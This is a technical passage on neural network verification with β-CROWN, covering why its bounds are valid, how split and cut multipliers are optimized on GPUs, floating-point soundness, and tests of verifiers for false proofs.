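Fix any slopes between 0 and 1 and any multipliers β ≥ 0. Let x be an input that belongs to the subproblem, so x lies in C and satisfies every split constraint. Backward propagation starts from the exact value f(x) and does four things to the expression:

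- It replaces the ReLU of each unstable neuron with a line. The pre-activation at x lies between l and u, so the line is on the safe side of the ReLU and the expression can only decrease. For a split neuron, ẑ = z or ẑ = 0 holds exactly at x, so nothing changes.
- It adds βⱼzⱼ for a neuron split as inactive, or −βⱼzⱼ for one split as active. Since x satisfies the split, this term is zero or negative, and the expression can only decrease.
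- It substitutes Wẑ + b for z, which leaves the value unchanged.
- At the input, it replaces the value of the linear function at x with its minimum over C, which can't be larger.

The final number is therefore at most f(x). Since x could be any input in the subproblem, the number is a lower bound on f over the whole subproblem.

The argument requires only that α and β stay within their permitted ranges. Gradient ascent must therefore clip both after every step, but it can stop at any iteration and keep the best bound found so far. Without clipping at zero, β could become negative and give a false bound. For example, the minimum of x over [−1, 1] subject to x ≤ 0 is −1, but β = −1 would turn the objective into x − x and give a lower bound of 0.

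The intermediate bounds l and u must also hold for every input in the subproblem. The same argument proves this one layer at a time, starting with the first hidden layer, where the pre-activations are linear in x. Wang and colleagues use separate slopes and multipliers for these calculations, and again any allowed values give valid bounds.

Splitting leaves every input in C in at least one subproblem, so the smallest of the subproblems' lower bounds is a lower bound on f over all of C. In the example, using β = 0.5 on both sides of the first split gives −0.25 for z1 ≤ 0 and −1.25 for z1 ≥ 0, so the proven bound for the whole square is −1.25. A verifier that runs out of time can still report the smallest bound among its subproblems.

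### How good the bound can get

Validity alone would be worth little if the bounds were always loose. Corollary 3.2.1 of the β-CROWN paper describes the best case. Write g(α, β) for the propagated bound, and keep the intermediate bounds fixed. Then

max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1, β ≥ 0 of g(α, β) = the optimum of the triangle LP with the split constraints.

The proof compares the maximum of g with the optimum of the LP's dual problem, which is to find the multipliers that give the highest bound. Given the best dual solution, setting α = γ/(ρ + γ), where ρ and γ are the multipliers for the triangle's lower sides, and copying β makes bound propagation return the dual optimum, so the maximum of g is at least that high. Conversely, any α and β correspond to a permitted dual solution with the same value, so the maximum of g can't exceed the dual optimum. By strong duality, a feasible LP with a finite optimum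 has the same optimum as its dual, so the maximum of g equals the optimum of such an LP. With cutting planes, the corresponding equality can fail.

The corollary describes the bound at the best α and β, but it does not guarantee that a program finds them. Wang and colleagues ran 20 iterations of Adam, a standard gradient method, with a step size for β that started at 0.05 and shrank by 2 percent each time. As long as the gradient stays constant, each Adam step is about as long as the step size, so 20 steps from β = 0 bring β to about 0.83. In the example's case z1 ≤ 0, this is enough because the best range starts at 0.5, which β reaches on the twelfth step. In the case z1 ≥ 0, the best range starts at 1, so the bound after 20 steps is about −0.59, while an LP solver would return −0.25. Both bounds are valid, but the looser one may lead to splits that the tighter one would have made unnecessary.

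### When gradient ascent can get stuck

More ascent steps are guaranteed to help only if the function has no local maxima lower than its global maximum. Concave functions have none, so ascent with suitable steps leads to the highest value from any starting point. If the line bounding each ReLU stays fixed, the bound is concave in β because it is a linear function of β minus the norm term ε‖a + Pβ‖∗.

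In a deep network, propagation switches between the terms A·αz and A·u(z − l)/(u − l) when β changes the sign of a neuron's coefficient A. For z between l and u, it always selects the smaller term. Both terms are linear in A, and the minimum of two linear functions is concave, so the switch preserves concavity.

This argument fails if propagation lets z leave the interval from l to u. That can happen after a verifier recomputes l and u under the split constraints, because the new bounds hold only inside the case while the final minimization runs over all of C. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1], an earlier split has established x ≥ −0.5, and propagation has arrived at

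5x + (1 − β)·ReLU(x),

where β belongs to a split in a later layer. Take l = −0.5, u = 1 and slope α = 0, and leave the earlier split's own multiplier at zero. For β from 0 to 1 the bound is −5, reached at x = −1. Above 1 the coefficient of the ReLU is negative, so propagation uses the upper line (x + 0.5)/1.5. This line is below zero at x = −1, and the bound rises by a third of a unit per unit of β until it reaches −2.5 at β = 8.5. A function that is flat and then rises is not concave. Ascent on this multiplier from β = 0 sees a zero gradient and never moves, so any improvement has to come from the multiplier of the earlier split.

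Optimizing the slopes together with the multipliers also destroys concavity, because the recursion multiplies slopes by multipliers from later layers. Optimizing the intermediate bounds does too, because they change the triangles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this larger problem is non-concave. The optimization may therefore return a weaker bound than the best one possible, but the bound is always valid.

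### Completeness without an LP solver

Unlike Fast-and-Complete, β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete without calling an LP solver, because of how it bounds the leaves of the search, where the verifier has split every unstable neuron.

In a leaf, every entry of D is 0 or 1 whatever the multipliers are, with no slopes left to choose and no triangles that depend on l and u. The network is linear, the split constraints are linear in the input, and the bound is concave in β, the only remaining variable. Ascent can therefore approach the best β. Wang and colleagues propose a line search, which tries different step lengths along the gradient, to avoid depending on a preset step size. By the corollary, the best β gives the LP's optimum, which is the exact minimum of f in the leaf because the LP no longer relaxes anything. The smallest of the leaves' minima is the minimum of f over C, and its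 sign determines whether the property holds.

The example has four leaves. The term for the first neuron is −β1z1 or +β1z1 depending on the split, and likewise for the second.

| Leaf | f in the leaf | Bound with β = 0 | Best multipliers | Best bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 1.75 − x2 | 0.75 | β1 = 0, β2 = 0 | 0.75 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 1.75 + 2x1 − 2x2 | −2.25 | β1 = 2, β2 = 0 | 1.75 |
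| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 1.75 − 2x1 + x2 | −1.25 | β1 from 1 to 2, β2 = 0 | 0.75 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | β1 = 0, β2 = 0 | 1.75 |

The smallest of the leaves' best bounds is 0.75, the true minimum of f on the square. Plain propagation, with β = 0, returns negative bounds in the two leaves where the neurons have opposite signs, and it has no neuron left to split. In the leaf with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, the multiplier β1 = 2 cancels 2z1 and leaves the constant 1.75.

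According to Wang and colleagues, the verifier usually finishes or times out on realistic networks before it has split every unstable neuron. One can therefore infer little from a verifier's completeness about which problems it can settle within an hour.

### Splits that contradict each other

Some combinations of splits cannot be satisfied by any input. Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1], one neuron has the pre-activation x − 0.5 and another x + 0.5. Splitting the first as active and the second as inactive requires both x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ −0.5.

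If propagation without multipliers gives the function ax + c, the splits add

−β1(x − 0.5) + β2(x + 0.5).

When both multipliers equal t, their terms in x cancel and leave t, so the bound is c − |a| + t, which grows without limit as t grows. Once the bound is positive, the verifier removes the subproblem like any other. This is correct because a subproblem without inputs contains no counterexample.

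The same thing happens whenever the constraints of the LP contradict each other. Some non-negative combination of contradictory linear inequalities yields an impossible statement. In this case, adding 0.5 − x ≤ 0 and x + 0.5 ≤ 0 gives 1 ≤ 0. The dual objective grows without limit as the multipliers increase in proportion to the weights in this combination. Before all neurons are split, however, the triangles may allow points that no real input produces. The LP then has a solution even though the subproblem is empty, and its bound stays finite until further splits make the constraints contradictory.

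A program can also miss a contradiction by stopping too soon. If c − |a| is −3, a value of t around 0.83 leaves the bound at about −2.17. The proof requires every remaining bound to be positive, so the verifier keeps the empty subproblem and splits it into two more empty ones. This can waste a lot of time, but it can't produce a false proof, because any lower bound is valid for an empty set.

Multipliers also make it possible to verify the network that Xu and colleagues used to show that plain propagation is incomplete. Its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), and the property is f ≥ 0. With the first neuron inactive and the second active, the bound becomes −x + β1x − β2x, which is zero for β1 = 1 and β2 = 0. In the opposite case it is x − β1x + β2x, and the same multipliers work. The constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 both hold at x = 0, so the bound cannot grow past zero, but zero is enough to prove the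 property.

### Rounding

All these proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so the order of addition can change a sum. In 64-bit floating point, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The bounds are sums of thousands of products, and a GPU may add the same numbers in different orders. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A computed bound could therefore be slightly above zero when the exact bound is slightly below it.

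Such errors can produce false proofs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed how to efficiently find cases where rounding makes two verifiers unsound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives a very small example for a different kind of certifier, one that bounds how fast the outputs can change with the input. The network has two outputs, a tiny positive weight times x and its negative, so the predicted class changes at x = 0. An existing certifier rounded the rate of change to 0, which would mean no perturbation could change the class. The formally verified program instead returned a safe limit of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

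The standard remedy is to round every operation in the safe direction, so that a computed lower bound never exceeds the exact one. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) does this in a verifier for control systems. The verifier treats the stored 64-bit parameters as exact numbers, computes coefficients as exact fractions and rounds the resulting bounds outward. It may reject a candidate based on ordinary floating-point results, but it uses only outward-rounded bounds to approve one.

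Weak duality reduces the computation this remedy needs for β-CROWN. Any α and β in range give a valid bound, even if rounding disturbed the gradient steps that found them. A verifier could therefore optimize in fast arithmetic and use directed rounding only for the final evaluation of each bound it relies on, including the intermediate bounds.

Even that would prove the property only for the ideal network with exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network also rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. They proved that interval arithmetic covers the computed output if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, this guarantee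 does not hold, and running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help.

To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered an image classifier so that it worked normally in some computing environments and misclassified almost everything in others. They ran ten verifier configurations, including three of β-CROWN with branch and bound and one of GCP-CROWN. All ten missed the harmful behavior when it depended on numerical precision. When it depended on the order of operations, all ten detected the easiest of three versions but missed the hardest.

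The 64-bit versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN withstood an older attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors inside the verifier, but MIPVerify, which relies on a MIP solver, did not. Avoiding such a solver thus removed one source of error but not the gap between the ideal and the deployed network.

An attacker built these networks knowing how the verifier and the deployment computed their results. The experiment shows that a proof about the ideal network can't rule out such tampering. It does not measure how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary trained network, where a bound well above zero leaves more room for small errors.

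Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of operations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), records the PyRAT developers' claim that their verifier maintains floating-point soundness on CPUs. Its description of α,β-CROWN includes no comparable claim.

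Checking the network's program code with its actual floating-point operations would close the gap, but current tools can do this for few networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks. No tool correctly proved more than 76 properties. ESBMC, one of the two that reached 76, gave no wrong answers in that configuration but ran out of time or memory on 750 tasks. Several others gave wrong verdicts.

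### Testing the programs

A verifier based on a correct theorem can also contain programming mistakes. These are hard to notice because the right answer to a difficult problem may be unknown. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created problems with known answers by training 26 small networks to misclassify selected inputs while resisting the usual attacks everywhere else. Strong attacks failed to find 206 of these planted counterexamples. Any verifier that reports a proof for a problem with a planted counterexample must contain an error.

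α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs for networks with average pooling, an operation that averages neighboring values. In the version that splits neurons, α,β-CROWN "verified" 10 of the 20 false properties of this kind. The cause had nothing to do with multipliers or rounding. The auto_LiRPA library, which both verifiers use, assumed that the averaging windows never overlap or leave gaps, and it silently computed wrong bounds when they did. Its developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues shared the test cases.

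The other 137 relevant counterexamples were in plain ReLU networks, and no verifier reported a false proof on any of them. This is some evidence that the split multipliers are implemented correctly, but it is limited because the problems were hard. Each verifier had 100 seconds, and a verifier that times out can't reveal a mistake. On unaltered problems for the same convolutional networks, α,β-CROWN with neuron splits completed 17.5 to 45 percent of the proofs, depending on the architecture.

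The annual verification competition now includes problems of this type, along with a set of 100 networks that encode logical formulas with known answers. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for an incorrect one. For 2026 the organizers tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted inputs that violated the specification by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and a fixed program on a CPU computed the output. Counterexamples whose outputs met the conditions only within 10⁻⁴ still earned points but could not overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that the details of the arithmetic can still change which side of the boundary a very close input falls on.

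In the regular track that year, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and had one incorrect result or missing counterexample, while NeuralSAT had 94 such failures. These counts combine the two kinds of failure and may omit false proofs for which no tool found a counterexample. The organizers eventually want to require a proof that a separate program can check. For β-CROWN, such a proof could consist of the tree of splits and the slopes and multipliers used for each bound, since a checker can recompute the bounds from these without repeating the search.

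## Optimizing multipliers for many subproblems on a GPU

A hard property can require bounds on many thousands of subproblems, each with its own slopes and multipliers to optimize. β-CROWN processes the subproblems in large batches, so one pass through the network improves all the bounds in a batch.

### The branch-and-bound loop

The verifier first bounds the original problem. There are no splits yet and therefore no multipliers, so this step is bound propagation with optimized slopes. If the bound is not positive, the problem goes onto the list of unsettled subproblems, and the verifier repeats these steps:

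1. Pick a batch of B subproblems from the list.
2. Choose one unstable neuron in each and split it, which gives 2B subproblems.
3. Propagate backwards through the network to compute a lower bound for each.
4. Compute the gradient of each bound with respect to its α and β, and move both a small step in the direction that raises the bound.
5. Clip the slopes to the interval from 0 to 1 and replace negative multipliers with 0.
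6. Go back to step 3 until the iterations run out or a stopping rule applies.
7. Drop the subproblems with a positive bound and put the others back on the list, together with their splits, bounds, slopes and multipliers.

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) runs a similar loop but computes bounds differently. It picks the subproblems with the lowest lower bounds. The verifier has to settle these anyway, and the lowest of their bounds is the one it can report for the whole problem if time runs out. In the experiments, B ranged from 100 to 1,600, and the verifier computed up to 45,000 bounds at once when it also updated intermediate bounds.

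Wang and colleagues (2021) ran β-CROWN on batches of up to 4,096 subproblems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on verifying controllers, describes processing tens of thousands at once. The search starts from a single problem and at most doubles the number of subproblems in each round, so it takes at least 12 rounds to reach 4,096.

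### One matrix product for the whole batch

All the subproblems share the same network weights W. They differ in which neurons they split, in their slopes and multipliers, and sometimes in their intermediate bounds. The program can stack the coefficient vectors of all the subproblems as the rows of one matrix. At a linear layer, it multiplies the whole matrix by the same W. At a ReLU layer, each row needs its own D and multipliers, but applying them takes only entrywise multiplication and addition.

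The two cases of the example's first split make a batch of two. Call the multiplier t in the case z1 ≤ 0 and s in the case z1 ≥ 0, and keep the old bounds on z2. Both rows start as the output weights (2, −1). At the ReLU layer they become

(t, −0.5) and (2 − s, −0.5).

The first layer's weights are (1, −1) for z1 and (2, −1) for z2. Multiplying both rows by this matrix gives

(t − 1, 0.5 − t) and (1 − s, s − 1.5),

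which are the coefficients of x1 and x2 found earlier for each case separately. A batch of 4,096 has more rows but needs the same sequence of operations.

Automatic differentiation computes the gradients, as Wang and colleagues point out. As in network training, the software records each operation and applies the chain rule to the record. It differentiates a single number, so auto_LiRPA adds up the bounds of the whole batch by default, according to its *Bound Options*. No subproblem's bound depends on another's multipliers, so the derivative of the sum with respect to t equals the derivative of the first bound. Adam also scales the step for each variable separately, so one step on the batch changes every variable exactly as a separate run for each subproblem would.

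The subproblems in a batch may have different numbers of splits. Adding entries with β = 0 to those with fewer splits gives every row of the batch the same length without changing the result.

### Starting values

A new subproblem differs from its parent by one split, so it is natural to start from the parent's slopes and multipliers. Only the new split's multiplier, β, has no previous value. Starting it at zero is always allowed, but can make the first bound much worse than the parent's. In the example, the original problem had a bound of −0.25, while its two subproblems start at −1.25 and −2.25 with β = 0.

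The parent's slope gives a better starting value for β. Suppose propagation through the parent reached the neuron with a coefficient A ≥ 0 and used the slope α, so that the neuron contributed αAz. In the inactive case the neuron contributes βz, so β = αA reproduces the parent's term. In the active case it contributes (A − β)z, so β = (1 − α)A reproduces that term. If all other values are copied and the intermediate bounds are unchanged, both cases start exactly at the parent's bound.

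In the example, A is 2 and the best slopes before the split range from 0.25 to 0.5. The formulas convert these slopes into the best multipliers for both cases, which range from 0.5 to 1 for z1 ≤ 0 and from 1 to 1.5 for z1 ≥ 0. If A is negative, the parent subproblem used the upper side of the triangle. The natural starting value is then β = 0, because the split replaces that line with the exact value of the ReLU.

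### Step sizes and stopping rules

Some settings have changed since 2021. MathWorks lists the current defaults of α,β-CROWN in *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation of an interface it added to MATLAB in 2026.

| Setting | Wang and colleagues, 2021 | auto_LiRPA default | MATLAB interface default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations per batch | 20 | set by the user | 50 |
| First step size for α | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
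| First step size for β | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Factor per iteration | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Batch size | up to 4,096 | set by the user | 64 |

More iterations let a multiplier move further. With a constant gradient, β goes from 0 to about 0.83 in 20 steps and about 1.59 in 50. In the case z1 ≥ 0 with the old intermediate bounds, β reaches the best range on the 26th step.

The slopes now move much less. Fifty steps, with a step size that starts at 0.01, shift a slope by about 0.32, which is not enough to cross the interval from 0 to 1. Such small steps suit these slopes because they already have good values from the original problem. That optimization takes 100 iterations by default and starts with a step size of 0.1.

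These defaults are starting points. For ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the developers' configuration uses a batch size of 1,000 and 10 iterations, as MathWorks shows in a worked example.

The optimization can also end early. auto_LiRPA lets the user supply a test to apply to each subproblem separately, such as whether its lowest bound has passed a threshold. With the threshold at zero, a subproblem passes as soon as its bound proves the property. The optimization can also stop after 10 iterations without improvement. The library then returns the best α and β it has saved. By default it starts saving only in the second half of the iterations, because early values are rarely worth the time it takes to copy them. These rules are safe because every allowed α and β gives a valid bound.

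### Why linear programming solvers fit GPUs poorly

A verifier could instead hand every subproblem in the batch to an LP solver, but the two standard kinds of solver do not suit GPUs well. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) explains why. A CPU has a few powerful cores that can each follow a complicated sequence of instructions. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that share control units, so it is fast when many cores do the same arithmetic on different numbers.

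The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. Each move, called a pivot, depends on the result of the one before, so little of a single run can be done in parallel. Running thousands of simplex solvers side by side on a GPU would not help much either, since each would need different pivots, and a different number of them. Interior-point methods, the other standard choice, repeatedly solve systems of linear equations. Parts of that work can run in parallel, but most of it is sequential. On 383 test problems, Lu and Yang found that GPUs sped up sparse matrix-vector multiplication far more than they sped up the matrix factorizations that interior-point methods rely on.

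Simplex has one advantage in branch and bound. A neuron split changes a single bound, so the solver can start from the previous optimum and often needs only a few pivots. Bound propagation has to make up for this by working on many more subproblems at the same time.

Newer methods can also solve LPs in batches. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that takes alternating gradient steps on the LP's variables and its multipliers. Multiplying by the constraint matrix and its transpose takes the most computation. If the LPs in a batch share this matrix and differ only in bounds or objectives, one matrix product is enough for all of them, as in β-CROWN. In a timing test on one GPU, these products took about 0.03 milliseconds for any batch size from 32 to 512. When an LP finishes, the program moves its column to the end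 of the batch so later products can skip it.

Blin and colleagues use these batches for two supporting tasks in mixed integer programming. They test which variable to split by solving both resulting LPs for every candidate, and they tighten the bounds of each variable. *B$^3$-PWL* (2026) goes further and solves batches of LPs on the GPU for the ordinary subproblems of a branch-and-bound search. It addresses problems with piecewise-linear functions, not neural network verification, and credits α,β-CROWN with pioneering the combination of GPUs and branch and bound for verification.

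Neuron splits would fit this scheme. With the ReLU indicators δ in the LP, splitting a neuron only fixes its δ at 0 or 1, so all subproblems share a constraint matrix as long as the intermediate bounds stay the same. Bound propagation would still have less to optimize, because the recursion in β-CROWN computes the multipliers for the layer equations exactly by substitution and leaves only α and β. The batched LP method has to find all of those multipliers by iteration. In β-CROWN, even the first pass gives a valid bound.

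### How much the GPU contributes

Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN on a single CPU core, which separates the effect of the method from that of the hardware. They used two CIFAR-10 networks from a standard benchmark.

| Network | One CPU core | One GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 249 s | 118 s | 2.1 |
| Deep | 47 s | 5.7 s | 8.2 |

The GPU is faster on both, but by less than you might expect from thousands of cores. The figures are averages over all the properties of a network. This narrows the gap, because a property that times out on both machines adds the same number of seconds to both averages, however many more subproblems the GPU examined. The CPU results also show that β-CROWN works without a GPU, with the same propagation replacing the LP solver on either machine.

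Computing tighter bounds on fewer subproblems can still work better in some settings. *Fit-LRP* (2026), which verifies safety properties of computer-controlled physical systems, optimizes the final linear bound exactly with linear programming on a CPU. Combined with existing methods for tightening intermediate bounds and discarding subproblems, this approach can outperform GPU-based branch and bound on some of the hardest instances. It does not yet run on GPUs, and *Fit-LRP* identifies the conflict between GPU-based intermediate bounds and CPU-based final bounds as an obstacle to handling larger systems.

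### Optimizing the intermediate bounds as well

The loop so far keeps the intermediate bounds l and u fixed. In the example, this prevented a proof, because the bound stayed at −0.25 in both cases even with the best multiplier. β-CROWN can also optimize l and u, using separate slopes α′ and multipliers β′ for each neuron's backward pass.

Take the upper bound of z2 = 2x1 − x2 in the case z1 ≤ 0. Since this is a maximum, the multiplier term has to be zero or positive inside the case, so it is −β′z1:

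z2 ≤ z2 − β′z1 = (2 − β′)x1 + (β′ − 1)x2.

The maximum over the square is |2 − β′| + |β′ − 1|. It is 3 for β′ = 0 and falls to 1 for any β′ from 1 to 2. The lower bound remains −3 because the corner (−1, 1) belongs to this case and has z2 = −3. So z2 lies in [−3, 1]. For z1 ≥ 0, the same calculation raises the lower bound from −3 to −1 and leaves the upper bound at 3, so z2 lies in [−1, 3]. These bounds hold even though the two neurons are in the same layer, because weak duality only requires that both be functions of the input.

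Each case now has a smaller triangle for the second neuron. The upper side was (z2 + 3)/2 before. For z1 ≤ 0 it becomes (z2 + 3)/4, and the bound on the output is

f ≥ βz1 − (z2 + 3)/4 + 1.75 = (β − 0.5)x1 + (0.25 − β)x2 + 1.

For z1 ≥ 0 the upper side becomes 3(z2 + 1)/4, which gives

f ≥ (2 − β)z1 − 3(z2 + 1)/4 + 1.75 = (0.5 − β)x1 + (β − 1.25)x2 + 1.

| Case | Bounds on z2 | Output bound with β = 0 | Best β | Best output bound |
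|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | [−3, 1] | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| z1 ≥ 0 | [−1, 3] | −0.75 | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.25 |

Both best bounds are positive, so the verifier has proved the property after one split. The case z1 ≥ 0 needs both kinds of multiplier, because its bound can't rise above −0.25 without β′ and stays at −0.75 without β. The multipliers do not have to be optimal. Under a constant gradient, 20 steps from zero would end at about β′ = 0.83. With that value, z2 lies in [−3, 1.34] or [−1.34, 3], and the best output bounds are still positive, at about 0.5 and 0.13.

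In joint optimization, the program computes l and u from α′ and β′, builds the triangles from them, propagates the output bound, and then differentiates through the whole calculation. The gradient for β′ measures how much a tighter l or u would improve the final bound, so the optimization tightens the intermediate bounds that matter for the property. Wang and colleagues note that this can make the bounds tighter than those of a typical LP verifier.

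### The price of tighter triangles

Joint optimization can add up to about L²d² variables for a network with L layers of d neurons, because there are about Ld intermediate neurons and the backward pass for each can involve up to about Ld slopes. For five layers of 1,000 neurons, that is 25 million variables. At four bytes each, they take 100 megabytes, and every subproblem in the batch needs its own set.

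To reduce the number of slopes, all the neurons in a layer can share one set in their backward passes. This leaves L sets of about Ld slopes, or L²d in total, which is 25,000 in the same network. Shared slopes are still between 0 and 1, so the bounds remain valid, but one set can't be ideal for all thousand neurons in a layer. auto_LiRPA offers this option for very large models and describes the resulting bounds as slightly looser.

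Memory remains a practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, spread auto_LiRPA's calculations over several GPUs with two techniques used to train large models. In one of them, each GPU stores part of the weights and collects a full layer only when needed. The bounds matched those from one GPU bit for bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on wide fully connected networks. During branch and bound with optimized slopes, the separate slopes for each intermediate neuron were a bigger obstacle than the weights.

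Updating every intermediate bound also adds computing time to each iteration. Improving only the output bound means propagating one row of coefficients per subproblem, and updating the intermediate bounds takes two more rows for each neuron, one for l and one for u. In the example, the two approaches happen to propagate the same total, six rows per iteration, if no subproblem finishes early. A verifier that recomputes the bounds of z2 propagates three rows in each of two subproblems. A verifier that keeps the old bounds propagates one row in each of the two, then splits the second neuron in both and propagates one row in each of the four leaves.

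In a network with thousands of neurons, recomputing all the bounds for one subproblem takes thousands of rows. The same amount of computation could bound thousands of other subproblems, so Wang and colleagues computed most intermediate bounds only once, before branching. auto_LiRPA also keeps intermediate bounds fixed by default when it optimizes α and β.

The best balance depends on the network. For small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with 100 or 200 neurons per layer, Wang and colleagues found it quite helpful to tighten the intermediate bounds with a MIP solver before the search. The later method *Clip-and-Verify* tightens them during the search without calling an LP solver.

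## Adding cutting planes to bound propagation

In the example, the triangle LP has its optimum at x1 = x2 = 1, where ẑ1 = 0 and the triangle lets ẑ2 rise to 2. The real network can't produce these two values together. Since z2 = z1 + x1 and x1 is at most 1, z2 never exceeds z1 + 1, so ẑ2 never exceeds ẑ1 + 1. The inequality

ẑ2 − ẑ1 ≤ 1

is therefore a cut. It holds for every input in the square and excludes the point that makes the relaxation loose.

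A cut enters the bound in the same way as a split constraint. Move everything to the left side, multiply by some λ ≥ 0, and add the result to f:

f ≥ 2ẑ1 − ẑ2 + 1.75 + λ(ẑ2 − ẑ1 − 1) = (2 − λ)ẑ1 + (λ − 1)ẑ2 + 1.75 − λ.

At λ = 1 the second neuron's term cancels, leaving ẑ1 + 0.75. Since ẑ1 is never negative, f is at least 0.75, which is the exact minimum. This one cut proves the property without branching, whereas splitting the first neuron left the bound at −0.25 until the verifier also recomputed the bounds on z2.

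| Cut multiplier λ | Bound with the best slopes |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.25 |

Any multiplier strictly between 0.25 and 1.75 is enough for the proof. Whether gradient ascent reaches that range depends on its settings. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced GCP-CROWN, usually took 20 Adam steps, starting with a step size of 0.02 for λ and reducing it by 10 percent each step. Under a constant gradient, this moves λ from 0 to about 0.18 and the bound to about −0.07. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* reports the same initial step size on one group of benchmarks, but reduces it by only 2 percent each step. With those settings, λ reaches about 0.33 and the bound is positive.

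GCP-CROWN is sound even with a poorly chosen multiplier, but only if the cuts it receives are valid. The similar inequality ẑ2 − ẑ1 ≤ 0.5 is invalid because it fails at x1 = x2 = 1. With λ = 1, it would give a "bound" of 1.25, which is above the true minimum.

### The general form

GCP-CROWN accepts any collection of linear inequalities of the form

Σᵢ (H⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ + G⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ + Q⁽ⁱ⁾δ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≤ d,

where the sum runs over the layers. Each row of the matrices, together with one entry of d, is one cut. H holds its coefficients for the pre-activations, G those for the post-activations, and Q those for the ReLU indicators δ of the unstable neurons. A cut may also involve the inputs, because x is ẑ⁽⁰⁾. In the cut above, H and Q are zero, the row of G is (−1, 1), and d is 1.

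With N cuts, λ is a vector of N non-negative multipliers. At any real input, every row of the sum is at most d, so adding

λᵀ[Σᵢ (H⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ + G⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾ + Q⁽ⁱ⁾δ⁽ⁱ⁾) − d]

to f can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Bound propagation then starts from this sum instead of from f. The constant −λᵀd joins the bound at the beginning, while the other terms wait until the backward pass reaches their layer. Suppose the pass arrives at layer i with the coefficients A⁽ⁱ⁾ for ẑ⁽ⁱ⁾. It then takes these steps:

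1. Add λᵀG⁽ⁱ⁾ to A⁽ⁱ⁾. Call the result Â⁽ⁱ⁾.
2. Replace each ReLU according to the sign of its entry in Â⁽ⁱ⁾, taking account of λᵀQ⁽ⁱ⁾ if the neuron is unstable.
3. Add λᵀH⁽ⁱ⁾ to the resulting coefficients of z⁽ⁱ⁾.
4. Substitute W⁽ⁱ⁾ẑ⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ for z⁽ⁱ⁾ and continue with the previous layer.

The order matters because λᵀG can change the sign of a coefficient, which determines whether the bound uses a line above or below the ReLU. In the example, ẑ2 starts with the coefficient −1, so the bound uses the upper side of its triangle, which causes the error. Raising λ to 1 reduces that coefficient to zero and removes the error.

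A cut that spans several layers still has only one multiplier. If the cut limits a third-layer neuron to at most 1 more than a first-layer neuron, the pass adds λ to the third-layer neuron's coefficient and subtracts λ from the first-layer neuron's. Gradient ascent on λ accounts for both changes because it differentiates the final bound.

If no cut contains an indicator, step 2 is ordinary CROWN. With split multipliers included, the coefficients of z⁽ⁱ⁾ are then

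(A⁽ⁱ⁾ + λᵀG⁽ⁱ⁾)D⁽ⁱ⁾ + λᵀH⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾.

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) derived this formula for a verifier called MN-BaB in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. Their cuts link the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs within one layer, which is enough to get past the barrier that limits single-neuron relaxations. They note that the method extends to constraints across layers if the multipliers enter at the start of the backward pass.

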